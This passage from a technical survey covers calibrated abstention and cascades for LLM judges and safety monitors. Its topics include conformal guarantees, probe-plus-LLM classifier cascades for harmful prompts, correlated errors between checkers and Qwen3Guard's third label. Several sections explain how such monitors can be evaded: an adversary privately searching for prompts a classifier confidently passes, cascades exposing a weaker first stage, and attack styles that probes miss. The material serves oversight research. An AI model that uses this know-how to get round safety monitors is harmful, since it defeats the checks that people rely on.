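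Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids this loss. The developer sets the order of the thresholds in advance, normally from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full 90% confidence and stops at the first failure. In the example, the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the developer uses 0.90 and the judge decides 40% of cases. No correction is necessary, because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

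The procedure guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the threshold's true selective risk is at most 5%. If many developers each collected their own 500 labelled cases and followed this procedure, at most about one in ten would get a threshold whose true risk exceeds 5%. Split conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee, because its 90% is an average over all those developers, and a developer who drew an unlucky sample may fall below it.

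Strict targets require many labels. Even with no errors, it takes 45 accepted verdicts to support a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, and 230 to support a limit of 1%. This requirement also affects where the sequence of thresholds should start. If the strictest threshold accepts only 20 cases, its bound is 10.9% even with no errors, so the procedure stops immediately. When no threshold passes, Learn-then-Test returns none.

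### The least abstention that any method needs

No choice of threshold can make up for a judge that is wrong too often. Suppose a judge errs on a share m of all cases, and the developer wants an error rate of at most a among the cases it decides. Let c be the coverage. The errors among decided cases can make up at most a × c of all cases. The rest must be among the cases where the judge abstains, which make up 1 − c of the total. Therefore

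m ≤ a × c + (1 − c),

and rearranging gives

abstention = 1 − c ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a).

A judge that is wrong in 20% of cases has to abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of them to reach an error rate of 5% on the rest. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 200 are wrong. A perfect selector would drop only wrong verdicts, and dropping 158 of them would leave 42 errors in 842 verdicts, just under 5%. Dropping 150 would leave 50 errors in 850 verdicts, or 5.9%.

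*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proves a slightly more general form of this limit and applies it to six language models on eight datasets. With a target error rate of 10% for extracting names from news text, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error of 24% would have to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a base error of 42% on at least 35.6%. On a set of difficult trivia questions with an average error of 80%, models would have to abstain on at least 78%. A developer can calculate this minimum from a small labelled sample before calibrating anything.

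Real judges have to abstain more than the minimum because their confidence doesn't rank errors perfectly. If confidence were pure noise, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and the only way to meet the target would be to abstain on everything. Graded errors also make the target harder to meet. If every output is 20% wrong, rather than one in five being entirely wrong, abstaining on some of them leaves the average error unchanged.

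Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets no higher than 20%. The method could certify a threshold for only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound, and most of these were for tasks on which the models already made few errors. Over five random splits, error on new cases from the same dataset exceeded the target for only 1 of 261 thresholds certified with the simplest bound and 1 of 409 certified with the most sensitive one.

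### LLM judges with a guaranteed agreement rate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues brought this approach to LLM judges. Their judge decides which of two answers is better only when its confidence clears a threshold certified by fixed-sequence testing. The method guarantees that, on the pairs it decides, the judge matches the human majority at least as often as the user specifies.

Since the judges' own probabilities were unreliable, the researchers measured confidence differently. They prompt the judge five times, each time with a few example choices from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it gives. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to even and confidence is low. This method reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 21.7 to 9.5 points and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. If a cheap judge has low confidence, the case goes to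 a stronger one, and the system abstains only if that judge's confidence is also low.

With 500 labelled cases and 90% confidence, the system met a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries in 90.8% of the 1,000 splits, and decided 55.7% of pairs. On chatbot conversations, it met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, decided 63.2% of pairs and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on about 78% when it judged every pair. The theory predicts success rates just above 90%, and the untested thresholds had far lower rates. The system also tended to abstain where people disagreed. Average agreement among annotators was 81.5% on the pairs it left undetermined and 90.2% on those it decided.

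*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method from preferences to facts. Its judge decides whether an answer to a trivia question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its confidence is too low, it receives three web search results and tries again. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains. The same researchers earlier built *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates abstention for pairwise judges after correcting for their preference bias.

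The experiments cover four judges, the answers of two models, and 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with half of the questions used for calibration. In every combination, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was at or below the target. For one 8-billion-parameter judge and a target error rate of 20%, coverage was:

| Dataset | No search | With search | With search, corrected for multiple testing |
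|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |

On HotpotQA and NQ-Open, the judge with search agreed with the labels on about 82% of the verdicts it gave. The minimum from the previous section partly explains the low coverage without search. Without search, the judge was wrong on 46% of NQ-Open cases, so even a perfect selector could have decided at most 67.5% of them. The judge decided only 7%, mostly because its confidence score ranks errors poorly.

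Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain in coverage to the retrieved evidence, but much of it seems to have come from the wording of the search prompt. Even without new evidence, that wording apparently changed the judge's confidence scores a great deal. In one control, they used the search prompt but left the space for results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA was 57%, compared with 5% for the first attempt alone and 74% with real results. When they only asked the judge to check its first verdict, coverage was 7%.

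The last column of the table matters more for the guarantee. The headline thresholds are the pair with the highest coverage among all pairs that pass the test, and with 1,000 calibration questions there can be up to a million pairs. Each test is valid alone, but the guarantee doesn't account for choosing the best pair. With a Bonferroni correction for the search, the guarantee holds, but coverage on NQ-Open drops from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and that the uncorrected thresholds met the target in practice. That is plausible, but a developer who needs the formal guarantee can't rely on the higher figure. The developer can avoid the need for a correction by choosing a pair on one part of the labelled data and testing only that pair on another part.

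### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

A low selective risk can be worthless for safety if bad cases are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. A monitor that passes every action has full coverage and an error rate of 1%, so it meets a 5% target for selective risk but misses every harmful action. Developers of monitors therefore often control the false-alarm rate (the share of good cases that the monitor fails) or the miss rate (the share of bad cases that it passes).

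*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a single alarm threshold for monitoring text that a model is still writing. A separate verifier scores the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. The researchers choose the highest threshold that would have triggered alarms on no more than an acceptable share of outputs labelled safe.

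One version controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. The other controls it with high confidence for the developer's particular set, which requires more data. To support a false-alarm limit of 5%, the first version needs at least 19 safe outputs, all without an alarm, while the second needs 45 at 90% confidence.

The single threshold performed comparably to *E-valuator*, the sequential test that models how scores behave at each step. On mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant the final answer was wrong, *E-valuator* caught somewhat more of the bad solutions in some settings but took longer. The single threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution. Both approaches generally kept false alarms within the limit, although one version of *E-valuator* exceeded it at two strict settings. On harmful conversations, *E-valuator* caught the most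 in one dataset and the single threshold caught the most in the other.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. Monitors using a verifier trained for the specific task caught nearly all harmful outputs, while those using a general-purpose guard model on another dataset caught less than 80%. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm rate from over 90% to around 50%. The false-alarm limit does not prevent such losses, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which calibrates probe-based alarms, cites earlier evidence that even a score that ranks cases well may not give usable alerts at low false-alarm rates.

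This monitor has only two outcomes, but a developer could add a third by calibrating another threshold to limit misses. An output would fail if its lowest score was below the false-alarm threshold and pass if that score was above the miss threshold. With a weak verifier, the miss threshold is higher than the false-alarm threshold, and outputs whose lowest scores fall between the two are undetermined. As the verifier improves, the thresholds get closer until the undetermined band disappears.

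### Cases unlike the calibration set

All of these guarantees are averages over cases that resemble the labelled ones, so they don't apply to any particular case or type of case. Suppose 95% of a monitor's accepted verdicts concern routine file edits, of which 3% are wrong, and 5% concern deletions, of which 43% are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, so the monitor meets a 5% target even though its verdicts on deletions are nearly useless. The developer can calibrate the monitor separately for deletions if there are enough labelled examples of them.

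The guarantee also weakens if the inputs change after calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for the loss in split conformal prediction. It uses the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With a distance of 0.05, a 90% guarantee can fall to about 80%. In practice nobody knows this distance, so a developer can use the formula to see how quickly the guarantee can weaken, but not to calculate a corrected one.

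In experiments, whether a judge still meets its error target after its inputs change depends on the kind of change. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and the system still met its target in more than 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months and found that fewer than half of the top results were the same, but the error rate stayed below the target. In both cases the judge was about as accurate on the new inputs as on the old ones.

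Kotte made a larger change by calibrating on one dataset and testing on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' base error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so to meet the target they would have had to abstain on at least 33% of cases, even if they abstained only on cases they would have got wrong. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error did not reduce the number of failures. A monitor that was told the correct answer for every case, including those on which it had abstained, never exceeded the target error rate. It abstained whenever it lacked evidence that its error rate was low enough, and still decided 65% to 97% of cases where the target was realistic.

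Kotte also proves that this extra information is necessary if the change can be of any kind. A system that sees outcomes only for the cases it decides learns nothing while it abstains. Unless such a system never decides anything, an adversary can arrange the inputs so that it fails to meet its target. Having people review some of the undetermined cases therefore helps calibrate the system as well as resolve those cases.

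An adversary can defeat a fixed threshold more directly. Suppose a safety classifier's accepted verdicts are wrong 2% of the time on ordinary prompts. An attacker who tries many harmful prompts in private and submits only those the classifier confidently passes will make it wrong every time. The 2% figure still holds for ordinary prompts, but the attacker's prompts are not a random sample of them. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) points out that standard methods assume independent cases from one source, and instead treats abstention as a problem of learning continuously from partial feedback.

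### Who supplied the labels

Even if the inputs never change, calibration can only measure how often a judge disagrees with its labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for models that translate questions into database queries and abstain when unsure. Benchmarks usually mark a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. This is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. A stricter method runs both queries on several databases.

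The researchers calibrated abstention so that wrong answers would make up at most 10% of all questions. They then had two database experts judge the answers of two models without knowing how either automatic method had marked them. The same abstention rule had these error rates:

| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Several databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
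| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The rule's error rate was almost exactly on target when measured with its own labels, but when measured with the experts' labels it was about twice as high for one model and 75% higher for the other. These rates include abstentions in the total but don't count them as errors, so the error rate among the answers given is higher still. For example, if a model answered 80% of questions and its wrong answers made up 20% of all questions, 25% of its answers would be wrong.

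The stricter labels were not a safe substitute, since they understated the error rate the experts found for one model and overstated it for the other. The experts found fault with 15% to 18% of the answers that the stricter method accepted, but with only about 37% of those it rejected. Many of the other rejections may be due to ambiguous questions or faulty reference queries. The expert labels cover only one run of each of two models, and the experts left some questions unjudged. But the one-database labels understated the error rate by 6 to 12 points under all nine ways of handling those gaps and the experts' disagreements.

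Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same caution applies to LLM judges. Badshah and colleagues took their labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference. When they required an exact match with the reference instead, the coverage of a 14-billion-parameter judge on NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, because exact matching marks many correct answers as wrong. Jung and colleagues used human labels, but only one annotator labelled each pair in the chatbot conversations, so their guarantee there is for agreement with that annotator.

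Labels can also favour a confidence score that comes from the same source as they do. In the database study, the models wrote 50 queries for each question, and one measure of confidence was the share of queries that returned the most common result. The same database helped to produce this score and supplied the labels for testing it. Liu and colleagues tested four such scores on four models and found that every score looked better on every model when the labels came from the same source as the score. For the two models that the experts examined, building the score on several databases improved its AUROC by 8 to 9 points by the stricter labels. By the experts' labels, the improvement was 7 points for one model and 1.5 for the other, and the smaller improvement was not statistically significant.

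## Passing uncertain cases to a stronger checker

When an overseer abstains, software can pass the case to a better overseer. In a cascade, a checker that uses little compute scores every input and decides the clear cases, and a checker that uses more compute decides the rest. The first checker is often a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. The second is usually a large language model that reads the full text.

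In most cascades, an "undetermined" verdict is used only to decide where a case goes next and isn't kept in the final record. If a probe scores a prompt at 0.5 and the language model then passes it, the prompt is recorded as a pass, just like one the probe scored at 0.01. To tell the two apart later, the developer has to log the probe's score and which checker made the decision.

### Two cascades for harmful prompts

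*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each user prompt using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the prompt. The probe classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and those between its two thresholds go to a language model with written instructions. The language model can answer only pass or fail, so this cascade never abstains.

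Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers by a weighted error rate. They wanted to block almost no ordinary prompts, so they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, compared with 5 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, had an error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash reduced the error below that of either one alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a setting that sends fewer prompts to Flash, since sending 8% would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on everything if those prompts were of average length.

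A pair can beat both of its members if they are weak in different places, as these two are:

| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
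| Attacks using known jailbreaks | miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.) The pair's advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap in most settings. Sending more prompts to the language model also helped only up to a point, and then increased the error. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, although the researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to them.

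At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested a simpler cascade on prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The first stage passes every prompt that scores below a single threshold and sends all others to the strongest classifier, which makes the final decision. If the stages cost C₁ and C₂ per prompt, and the first sends on a share f of harmless prompts, the average cost is

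C₁ + f × C₂.

If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the large classifier (an illustrative figure) and passes 5% of prompts to it (f = 5%), the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. This estimate ignores harmful prompts because they are rare. The best first stages reduced compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

In this design, a prompt fails only if both stages flag it. If the second stage's threshold stays the same, adding the first stage can only turn fails into passes, which removes some false alarms and adds some misses. In some settings, the two stages together performed slightly better than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the stages making uncorrelated errors, which lets a lenient first stage remove many more false alarms than correct alarms.

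A second check can reduce false alarms but also let through more actions that should be blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on a coding agent's commands before they run. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags a command, the same model rereads the same input and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%.

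A cascade also gives attackers a weaker target, because the strong classifier never checks a prompt that the first stage confidently passes. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this, because the attacks in their data came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, without access to the probes. The researchers suggest letting the first stage return "unsure" and escalating only those cases, much as the Gemini cascade does. That would save money on clearly harmful prompts, but an attacker who can make the probe confidently pass a harmful prompt would still get through.

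### Uncertainty and delegation value

Escalating a doubtful case helps only if the second checker is more likely to be right about it. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, call this benefit the delegation value. For an input x whose true label is y, it is

v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x),

where the expert is the expensive model. This is the probability that the expert gives to the true label minus the probability that the probe gives to it. A positive value means that replacing the probe's score with the expert's moves the result towards the truth. If both give the true label 50%, the value is zero, and the call to the expert is wasted even though the probe could not be less certain.

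The researchers give two examples from a cascade that classifies conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes. They compare their method with an earlier rule that escalates the most uncertain inputs in a batch, up to a budget of 20%. In this comparison, each batch has 128 inputs. The rule defines "uncertain" as close to the middle of the batch's ranking rather than to a score of 0.5.

In the first example, the input was a report on a wrist MRI, which the dataset labels as low-stakes. The probe gave it a 5.1% probability of being high-stakes, so its verdict was correct. But this score was close enough to the middle to rank 24th for uncertainty, so the rule escalated it. The expert was almost certain that the report was high-stakes. The delegation value was therefore about 0 − 0.95, or −0.95, and using the expert's score would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Averaging the two scores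 gives 0.53, which is also wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

In the second example, a user asked a chatbot how to damage someone's car, and the chatbot explained how to puncture a tyre. The dataset labels this conversation as high-stakes. The probe rated it as almost certainly low-stakes and the expert rated it as almost certainly high-stakes, so the delegation value was close to +1. Because the probe was confident, the conversation ranked 100th for uncertainty and the rule did not send it to the expert.

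The true label of a new input is unknown, so the delegation value has to be predicted. Pona and colleagues train a second probe to do this from the same activations, using labelled examples that both the first probe and the expert have already scored. The cascade calls the expert if the predicted value is above a threshold, which is set using Learn-then-Test to keep calls within a budget. The second probe predicted −0.66 for the MRI report, so the report stayed with the first probe. For the conversation about the car, it predicted a value above the threshold of 0.39, so the conversation went to the expert.

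They tested the method on four datasets: Anthropic HH (conversations about online harm), MTSamples (clinical notes), MTS-Dialog (conversations between doctors and patients) and ToolACE (requests that involve software tools). The strong expert was Gemma-3-27B, which was much more accurate than the probe. The weak expert was Llama-3.2-1B, which was often less accurate than the probe. It is also the small model whose activations the probes read.

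With a 35% budget and the strong expert, the new method beat the uncertainty rule by 2.8 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of AUROC (here, the chance that a high-stakes input scores above a low-stakes one). With the weak expert, the gains were 6.6 points of accuracy and 4.4 points of AUROC.

Better selection explains most of the gain with the strong expert. When both methods had to escalate the same number of cases, predicted delegation value still scored higher than the uncertainty rule, by 3.8 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. With the weak expert, it also helped that the method could escalate fewer inputs than its limit. When allowed to escalate 80% of inputs, it escalated only about 35%, while the uncertainty rule always escalated as many as it was allowed. A rule that has to escalate every input and accept the expert's answers is only as accurate as the expert.

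The predictions only roughly match the true delegation value, with a rank correlation of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They still identified cases worth escalating to the weak expert. Its average delegation value was negative overall on all four datasets, but positive on all four among the cases the method selected at a 20% budget. Among the cases the uncertainty rule selected, the average was negative on both medical datasets. A developer who replaces the expert would need to retrain the second probe, because the new model will make mistakes on different inputs.

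### Mistakes that both checkers make

A cascade can give a different result from its second checker alone only on cases the first checker decides itself. If, among those cases, the first checker gets b right that the second would get wrong, and c wrong that the second would get right, the cascade gets b − c more cases right than the second checker would alone. It cannot correct cases that both checkers get wrong.

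*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. GPT-6, the fallback, costs 277 times as much per judgment. On 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with checkable answers, JEV chose the wrong answer 75 times and GPT-6 24 times. Both were wrong on 15 pairs, compared with about 5 expected if their errors were independent. GPT-6 could therefore correct at most 60 of JEV's 75 errors. The cascade could beat GPT-6 alone by at most 9 pairs, or 2.6 percentage points, and only if it always chose the correct answer when the two models disagreed.

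With a confidence threshold of 0.9, fixed before the test, the cascade sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. It was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The gain in accuracy came from the easier of two benchmarks. On the harder one, JudgeBench, the cascade sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, a difference within sampling error. In a live test on two new sets of pairs, with a separate threshold for each, the cascade sent 74% of pairs to GPT-6, matched its accuracy of 90.2%, and cost a quarter less.

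These savings depend on JEV being unsure when it is wrong, but JEV can be confidently wrong when the worse answer is written more elaborately. In such cases, 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared JEV with three low-priced LLM judges on human-rated datasets, including essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and checked how the other judges had answered. In 242 of the 252 verdicts (96.0%), the judges gave the same wrong answer as JEV, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same kind, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared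 with an expected 47.9%.

They then simulated cascades from the recorded verdicts. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a cascade that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated JEV's errors, and using them as the fallback gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge at either price level. On most datasets, though, the cascades matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

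A cascade based on uncertainty never escalates confident errors. If a developer sends a random sample of confident verdicts to the second checker, the results of Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that it would usually agree with the errors, and the developer would take that agreement as confirmation. To catch these errors, the sample needs labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. Some of the errors in their results may not be clear errors, because 62 of the 72 from datasets with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed.

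A fallback model from another company can still make the same mistakes as the first checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. A stronger fallback makes fewer mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to share the ones it still makes.

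A second checker is more useful if it draws on different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the rankings of inputs by a probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than those by two text classifiers, although all of them had the same kind of training data. Combining the probe with a classifier also helped more than combining the two classifiers. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests probes that detect when an agent is about to disclose a confidential value. It recommends escalating to a reviewer with different information, because a second check on the same input adds little.

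### When the last checker is also unsure

The cases that reach the last checker are hard for it too. Li and colleagues looked at 4,850 judgments, including 1,106 on which JEV's confidence was below 0.9. GPT-6 agreed with the benchmark labels on 75.0% of these uncertain cases and 94.4% of the rest, while JEV agreed on 67.7% and 94.7%. Escalation therefore helped, but about a quarter of GPT-6's verdicts on the uncertain cases were still wrong by those labels, some of which are themselves mistaken. In this cascade, GPT-6's verdict is final however unsure it is.

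A cascade can instead let its last model abstain, as the one that Jung and colleagues built does. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, add a person as a third tier after a small and a large language model. They keep two questions apart by estimating both the probability that an answer is right and how uncertain that estimate is. If the small model's answer has a low but fairly certain probability of being right, the large model tries. If the estimate itself is too uncertain, the case goes straight to a person. The large model's answers go through the same uncertainty check. The thresholds minimise

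P(error without abstaining) + λ_c × expected computing cost + λ_a × P(abstaining),

where λ_c and λ_a are the prices of computation and of a person's help. This extends Chow's rule with a charge for each model used.

The method assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the system learns the correct answer whenever it abstains. Both assumptions suit the science and medical exam questions in its experiments, which have answer keys, but not a monitor whose log lacks the fact needed to decide the case.

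A person may do worse than the model. Claude Code hands control to the user after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Once per session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

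This experiment tested people's attention more than their judgment. The commands were clearly dangerous, but the testers saw them among many routine requests. A person at the end of a cascade sees fewer cases and knows that they were difficult for a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Whoever decides last also needs a way to record "could not determine".

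## Cases on which the standard itself is disputed

Escalation works only if a higher-level checker can decide the case better. No checker can do so when the standard itself is disputed, because the facts are clear but reasonable raters or policies lead to different verdicts. For example, the two reviewers disagreed about whether "clean up" permitted a deletion. A stronger model would only add another interpretation of the rule, which the developer might mistake for the right answer.

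A developer can find out whether reviewers dispute the standard by changing what they receive. If they agree after reading more of the log, they lacked evidence. If they agree only after getting a more specific rule, the standard was in dispute.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Asking what the user meant by "clean up" may resolve an ambiguity, so ambiguity is partly a shortage of evidence. But learning more about a sentence won't settle whether it is a stereotype until someone defines the word more precisely. Clear policies can also conflict with each other. An app for crime writers may allow a graphic stabbing scene that a homework helper for children forbids.

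### How Qwen3Guard got its third label

Developers of safety classifiers often run into conflicting policies because many products use the same classifier. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) addressed this in Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that label prompts and responses as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The team describes the three labels as levels of severity, but its definition of "controversial" concerns disagreement. Under that definition, a mild insult that nearly every policy forbids would be unsafe, while a gory scene in a novel could be controversial.

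Few of the 1.19 million training examples fitted this description clearly, so Qwen created the label by a separate procedure:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one model is stricter than the other.
3. Let both models label B. If they agree, keep their label. If they conflict, label the example controversial.
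4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team then split the data again and used a larger model as a teacher to correct labelling errors.

The description of step 2 contradicts an earlier remark in the same document. Qwen first reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, so it labeled some borderline cases safe instead of unsafe. A few lines later, Qwen says the strict model had extra safe examples and the loose model had extra unsafe ones.

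Probability theory supports the earlier remark. Suppose an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a prompt a 60% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, or 43%, so the classifier labels the prompt safe. Doubling the unsafe examples instead raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The most likely explanation is that Qwen swapped the two descriptions. The labels would be the same whichever model is called strict, because the third class consists of the cases on which the models conflict. Anyone repeating the method should check on labelled data which model flags more.

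With these illustrative ratios, the two models conflict whenever the balanced classifier would have given a probability between 33% and 67%, so the third class, "controversial", roughly corresponds to middling scores. A prompt can fall in that range because similar training examples were labeled inconsistently, which suggests a dispute, or because the models interpret the prompt poorly, which is ordinary uncertainty.

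### Counting controversial prompts as safe or unsafe

Most safety benchmarks have only two labels, so Qwen scored each model twice, counting controversial cases as unsafe ("strict mode") and then as safe ("loose mode"). The measure is the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. If C is the number of unsafe prompts that the classifier correctly flags, then

F1 = 2C / (2C + false alarms + misses).

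The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model with PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, another guard model, on seven sets of English prompts. Scores are percentages, and the averages for the two fixed modes are calculated from the individual scores.

| Benchmark | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 | 74.1 |
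| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 85.6 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Average | 85.6 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Counting the third label, "controversial", as unsafe gives better scores on some benchmarks, and counting it as safe gives better scores on others, because the benchmarks apply different policies. Suppose a benchmark has 40 clearly unsafe prompts, 40 clearly safe ones and 20 disputed ones, and a classifier gets all the clear ones right and labels the other 20 controversial. If the benchmark's annotators were strict and marked 18 of the 20 as unsafe, counting controversial as unsafe gives an F1 score of 98% and counting it as safe gives 82%. If they were permissive and marked only 2 as unsafe, the same labels from the classifier give 82% and 98%.

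Qwen reports an average of 89.3 for this model, but that figure uses the better mode for each benchmark. With one mode fixed for all seven benchmarks, the model scores below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The 8-billion-parameter version also scores below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B when the mode is fixed. It averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, compared with a reported average of 90.0.

Choosing a mode for each benchmark is a reasonable way to test whether one of the settings can fit a given policy. A company that knows its own policy would choose the same way, using its own labelled sample. But the comparison gives Qwen3Guard two attempts at each benchmark and its rivals only one. A fair comparison would also adjust each rival's threshold for each benchmark.

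For chatbot responses, the choice of mode matters much less. Strict mode alone averages 83.6 on seven English sets, almost the same as the reported 83.7, and the best rival averages 79.9. Qwen suggests that benchmark designers disagree more about prompts because some allow borderline prompts and rely on the model to answer safely, while others want to block them before they reach the model.

In an ablation, the team trained the same model without the third label to find where the gain comes from. The comparison uses versions that predate the correction of labelling errors. The two-label model scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, while the better mode of the three-label model scored 80.9 and 90.9. Across all 14 sets of prompts and responses, the better mode beat the two-label model on nine, tied on two and lost on three.

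With a fixed mode, however, the third label did not raise the average score. The two-label model averaged 85.8 on the seven prompt sets, against 85.6 for the three-label model in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. Choosing the better mode for each prompt set raised the three-label model's average to 89.4. The third label was useful because it let the user choose between two policies without retraining the classifier.

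Some evidence also suggests that the "controversial" label covers both disputes between policies and the model's own uncertainty. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of prompts in dozens of languages, counting the 4-billion-parameter model's controversial verdicts as safe instead of unsafe lowers its F1 score from 87.5 to 74.7 in Spanish, but from 84.8 to 40.5 in Arabic. If the label captured only disagreement between policies, the two drops should be similar, unless the Arabic prompts are much more borderline. It seems likelier that the model often labels harmful Arabic prompts controversial because its interpretation of them is less certain. A better classifier could resolve those cases, so a developer who treats every controversial verdict as a policy question would leave avoidable errors in place.

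### Forced choice and response sets

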